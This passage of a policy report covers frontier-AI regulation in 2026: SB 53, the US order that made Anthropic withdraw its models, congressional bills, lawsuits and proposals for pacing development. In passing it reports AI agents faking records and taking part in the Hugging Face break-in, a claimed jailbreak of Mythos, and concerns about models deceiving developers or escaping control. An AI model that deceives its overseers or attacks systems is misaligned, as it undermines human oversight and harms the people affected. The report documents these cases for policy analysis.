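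Because a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework, it also has a reason to promise less. xAI's clause on shutting down a dangerous system is so loose that it is almost impossible to break, and vague wording can make even a firmer promise hard to enforce. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous about when those safeguards applied.

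California's duty to report incidents covers the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, whereas signatories of the EU code must report a serious security breach of this kind within five days.

It is also unclear whether California's definition covers the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The strongest argument for including it rests on a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did fake some of their records, but only as small experiments. OpenAI told the public a day after tracing the attack, well within the 15-day limit. An earlier report could have done more good, but the message board that one team noticed in late May would hardly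 have met the definition on its own.

The public has seen little enforcement so far. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months. In California only the attorney general can seek a penalty, through a civil suit. Incident reports there are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary of them is not due until January 2027.

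SB 53's whistleblower rules may matter more than its fines. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish these employees for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

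Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them monthly and share the reports with directors quarterly. But the new protection does not cover warnings to the press. A product engineer who happens to find a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. New York's original bill would have barred companies from firing employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

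### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Federal policy at first tried to avoid compulsion. President Trump was due to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The Miami Herald reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

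The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to devise a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers can then choose whether to give the government early access. The order, as quoted by Mondaq, says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

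Ten days later the government used a compulsory power anyway. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign person, even inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and would face penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night.

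A US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest AI models in 2026. The order was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced models. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

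The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used this power to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly, against a product on general sale and every foreign national in the world.

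The two sides also disagreed about the danger. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, in which a user asks the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said it had checked a report it believed was behind the order and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the government gave outsiders no evidence to test it against.

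Lutnick allowed a limited return on 26 June (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026) and lifted the controls four days later. He said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

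### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter allowing the limited return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. It had shown officials its plans for the model in advance and limited the release at their request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House later cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with executives. OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

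The delay was legally voluntary, since OpenAI received a request, not an order. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's models after the rival refused to wait. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

OpenAI's own rules do not explain the delay. OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the strongest version, was below its Critical threshold, because Sol had found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working attack. OpenAI used the time for two more weeks of testing by people, so the delay may have improved the product as well as satisfying officials.

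These two cases are the clearest examples of outside pressure changing what a developer did. Anthropic closed access within hours of receiving the letter, and OpenAI limited its launch because officials asked it to, though neither company wanted the restriction. But both restrictions mainly limited who could use a model, and did little about the risk that a model might act harmfully inside the company that built it.

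Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the informal system a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. An official who can block a model without publishing a reason can use that power to punish a company the government dislikes as well as to protect the public. Anthropic's supporters had reason to be suspicious, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk in February.

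### A secret framework and a voluntary accord

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts cheaper open models. Without the full text, outsiders could not check whether officials applied the same standard to every company.

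On 29 September, Trump signed a safety accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. It contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on a schedule. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

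Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal notes that it has no penalties for missing a date. The audit deadline will be most informative about the other four signatories, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have outside evaluators. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor and showing them very little.

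### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | What would change inside a company |
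|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Staff would have to satisfy outside reviewers but would have no binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Executives would need government approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the company | Models would have to pass tests before internal use as well as release, and the company would be liable for unintended actions its models took against others |

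The SAFE AI Act would change the most. It would require tests before internal use, which might have caught the research model that did much of the Hugging Face break-in, unlike approval before release. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

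Its main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart. At that rate, the company would release nine or ten more models before those measures took effect.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the others have none. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the president can still veto a bill, and overriding him requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

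The debate has nonetheless changed considerably in six months. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have suspended state AI rules. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The three December bills all leave stronger state laws in place, though Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version.

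In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for this, as well as for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter may have helped, but the groups cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers as the reason to act, and legislators could see those for themselves.

### Lawsuits

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026).

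OpenAI made its main changes in August and October, before the suit. It announced its embedded assessors on the day of the suit, but must have negotiated the terms earlier. A company often learns of an investigation well before a state sues, so the prospect of legal action may have contributed to the changes, though the incidents are a simpler explanation.

The suit could have more effect later, because a state that sues can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which none of OpenAI's voluntary evaluators can do. If the case gets that far, the documents and testimony could show why staff let the test continue after the warning of 27 June.

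Another case suggests that lawsuits can change a consumer product quickly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company announced parental controls within about a week and introduced them a month later. It had probably begun some of the work before the suit, but the timing suggests that the suit sped it up. Parental controls also cost much less than delaying a frontier model, so the example is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond if a lawsuit threatened its research.

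### Public opinion

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their own publication, *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

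These numbers are harder to connect to a company's decisions. When Sam Altman endorsed pacing in September, one reason he gave was to keep public confidence in American AI companies, so executives do at least think about public opinion. But the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and developers sped up over the next two years. Public unease therefore cannot by itself explain why OpenAI slowed down in August 2026.

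Public opinion probably has more effect through politicians. Voters cannot tell whether a company has protected its model weights, but they can vote for a candidate who promises inspections. The new bills fit this explanation, although the incidents that worried voters also worried legislators, who might have acted without public pressure.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision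 in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement did not harm the share sale, but twelve days after it appeared, Anthropic announced its training delay and the 14-day wait, which directly addresses part of the criticism.

Anthropic had been moving toward a delay for months before the statement, so the order of events is weak evidence that the statement caused it. Dario Amodei had argued for pacing in September, and reassigning more than 100 technical employees takes planning. The run had also been due to start in November, so the company may have decided to delay it before the statement appeared. The criticism could still have affected when Anthropic announced the delay or how much it said. Internal messages from early November would be better evidence than the public dates.

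The statement may still have made it more damaging to go back on these promises. More than 1,000 people have already signed the charge that Anthropic does not keep its word, and shortening the 14-day wait next year would support that charge.

### Capture, small firms and China

Opponents of licensing fear regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Sacks opposed mandatory review for this reason, and some evidence supports him. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the companies that had read the White House framework were mainly the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a draft law Anthropic was circulating served the company's business interests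 and could make a dangerous release harder to stop.

These are good reasons to distrust rules that companies and officials write in private, but weaker reasons to have no rules, because the informal system also favours companies with access to the White House. A published standard, with reasons for each decision and a right of appeal, would at least let a small competitor see what it has to do. Large companies could still lobby over the standard, as they do in other industries.

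The worry about small firms is easier to address. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large developers. According to the text of SB 53 and the law firm Davis Polk, both states can also accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of their own, which would spare companies from reporting the same event several times.

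These exemptions can miss dangerous models, because a small company can build one and a more efficient company can reach the same ability with less computing. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The federal exemption for cheaper open models is harder to defend, since publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

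The objection about China depends on what a law slows down. Suppose American developers are four months ahead of the best open models, many of which are Chinese, and the government holds every American model for 30 days before release. American customers would lose about a quarter of the lead. But the loss would not grow with each new model, because companies could keep training the next one during the wait. Developers would lose a month of sales from each model, which matters more to a company that needs the money for research.

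Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could slow research to limit how fast models improve, and a foreign rival that did not slow down would catch up a little more each month. Supporters can reply that a lead is worth less if the leading company cannot control its models, and that laws requiring better protection of model weights would make it harder for China to steal the lead. Those replies justify some loss of speed, but they do not establish how much.

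Unpredictable government action can also hurt American companies abroad. Sobhan reports that after the June withdrawal, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to rely less on American AI. A foreign hospital or bank that fears another sudden shutdown has a reason to choose a model it can run on its own computers, and several of the best such models are Chinese.

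## Attempts by developers to slow down together

Developers could also agree on a common pace among themselves, without waiting for Congress. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to do this in 2023, when both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
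3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. Staff isolate the model, study why it failed and add safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme is less demanding than a general moratorium because only a failed test starts a pause. Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare because they are so disruptive, but they also didn't want dangerous models to pass, and they left open exactly what counts as failing. They also didn't define which models count as "similar". Most rivals could continue if the word covers only near-copies, but if it covers every large language model, one company's failed test would require all developers of such models to pause.

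They described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a developer comply:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore the pressure |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other participants | It may break antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | An agreement to stop if the auditor fails any participant's model | A developer can decline to take part |
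| Legal duty | The law requires it | A national law does not bind foreign developers |

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete, which can include agreeing to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust.

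Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back one they consider dangerous, but this difference may not protect them in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to low bids and unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is close to the argument for pacing.

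Other kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. When companies share safety research or write technical standards, American courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A company may also slow down on its own, even if its rivals happen to do the same, because this part of the law covers only agreements. The shared auditor is a doubtful case because the developers would still have agreed to stop together, although Alaga and Schuett thought that having a third party notify the other developers could avoid some antitrust concerns.

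Congress could remove the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown by passing an exemption. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but a customer or a smaller rival could still sue for damages.

### From the employees' statement to an agreement in principle

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for developers to pause jointly. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

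They did not ask any company to slow down, and they named no speed, date or limit. This probably helps explain why so many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's vice-president for AI safety, Anca Dragan.

The signatories also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that people must coordinate to slow down the race to survive. Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. He expected opponents to attack supporters for things the supporters did not want, and supporters to promise benefits that would never arrive.

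On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He also wanted mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He thought industry standards were most urgently needed for monitoring models for misbehaviour.

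A few days later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier developer would host embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support.

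Amodei argued for acting now because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

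Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, agreed in principle on pacing, though this does not commit their companies to any particular speed. State lawmakers have also called for a mutually agreed framework. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's calls for a slowdown with METR's findings on Anthropic's faster progress.

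In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. This is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the pace, though it doesn't mean Amodei is insincere.

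Developers have no binding agreement to slow down. The closest thing to a joint commitment is the nonbinding White House accord of 29 September, which does not limit how fast a company improves its models. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

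### The two proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei called for a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. Under his proposal, states could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

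Under his speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A regulator could extend the wait, according to the Chinese article *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (凤凰网, 2026).

The wait would matter more as research became more automated. Suppose a company takes six months to build each model using the previous one. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight months. If AI could build its own successor in two weeks, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from 14 days to 74, so the company would produce about five generations a year instead of 26. These figures overstate the slowdown, because work with the older model would continue during the wait.

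Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, though Amodei, its chief executive, would accept two or three months if the law bound everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how much coordination could lengthen the wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the difference to the pressure on developers to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei replies that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

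OpenAI's proposal, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", so that people remain in control of the future. Amodei's waiting period restricts how quickly one generation of AI can help build the next, but by itself it doesn't limit what the models can eventually do. If companies adopted only a capability limit like OpenAI's, they could still race until they came near it. The two rules could therefore work together, but a company could accept either one without the other.

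Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). 凤凰网 found few supporters among the replies to his and Altman's social media posts. One commenter accused both companies of wanting federal protection from Google, open models and China. Such replies are poor evidence of public opinion, since most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but antitrust law exists to address suspicions like the commenter's.

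### What to measure, and when to slow

A rule that applies to "significantly more capable" models needs a way to measure capability. Otherwise, a company could make many small improvements and never trigger the wait. On 22 November Pachocki proposed using pre-training loss, a measure developers already use in research.

During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often convert this to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and lower perplexity.

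*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Pachocki's plan would work. Each developer would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Developers could make these promises individually, which should carry less antitrust risk than a contract between them.

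One advantage of loss is that it has continued to track progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Researchers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published their loss curves, which developers rarely do.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer that had reached its loss limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also spend the delay finding better ways to train, then make a larger jump once it met the milestone.

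Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. To set a common limit, developers would need to test their models on the same text, keep that text out of their training data, and convert the scores to a common unit such as loss per character.

The companies had not settled these questions by 8 December. Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that they disagreed on the unit of measurement and the threshold for slowing down. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) also found that they agreed on measuring but not on the limit.

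They also differ on when work may resume. Pachocki's limits would hold a developer back until its safety work caught up. Amodei's wait would end after a set number of days unless a regulator extended it. Outsiders can easily check a date, but it may arrive before anyone understands the new model. A safety milestone is closer to what matters, but somebody has to judge whether the developer has reached it, and a developer judging its own work could declare success right away.

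Lorica suggests paying at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of building new models, and to whether monitoring is improving. AI's share of that work is closer to Kaplan's concern, which is AI improving itself without human oversight. It is also hard for outsiders to verify, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

### Acting without government

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has challenged the companies to act without waiting for the government. The challenge is fair, because Anthropic needed nobody's permission to wait 14 days and could have waited 60. Every developer could also adopt Pachocki's limits now, publish comparable measurements and invite evaluators to check them.

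The companies can reply that voluntary steps work only if each company trusts the others to take them, as in the two-firm game. A contract to hold back would create more trust, but it is also the kind of agreement most likely to break antitrust law. The administration Sacks advised could reduce that risk by reviewing a plan in advance. Until it does, the risk is a good reason not to sign a joint limit, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

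### The limit set by China

Even a perfect agreement among American developers would leave out China. Suppose the best Chinese developer is four months behind and keeps its present speed, while the Americans slow to half speed. After eight months, the Americans will have made four months' progress and the Chinese developer will have caught up. If the Americans slow down more, it will catch up sooner. However much they slow down, they can delay the date when someone first reaches a dangerous capability by at most four months, the length of their lead.

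The limit is looser if Chinese developers depend on American ones. A company that trains on American models' answers, or copies published methods, will have less to copy when the Americans slow down. The United States could also lengthen its lead. Mowshowitz's account of the November essay says that Amodei supports three bills to do this and thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But a few months is much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, so his plan needs either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

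Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks a domestic slowdown would be too short and wants an international deal. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has argued for an international body that could slow development.

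Each government would need a way to check that the other was not secretly training a stronger model. The United States would also be asking China to accept a common limit while restricting Chinese access to advanced chips, and China could reasonably suspect that the limit was meant to preserve the American lead.

The US government's position is mixed. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that the president had refused to cooperate with China despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. But Amodei praised the White House for taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help one country warn the other about an escaped agent, but it would not slow down either country's developers.
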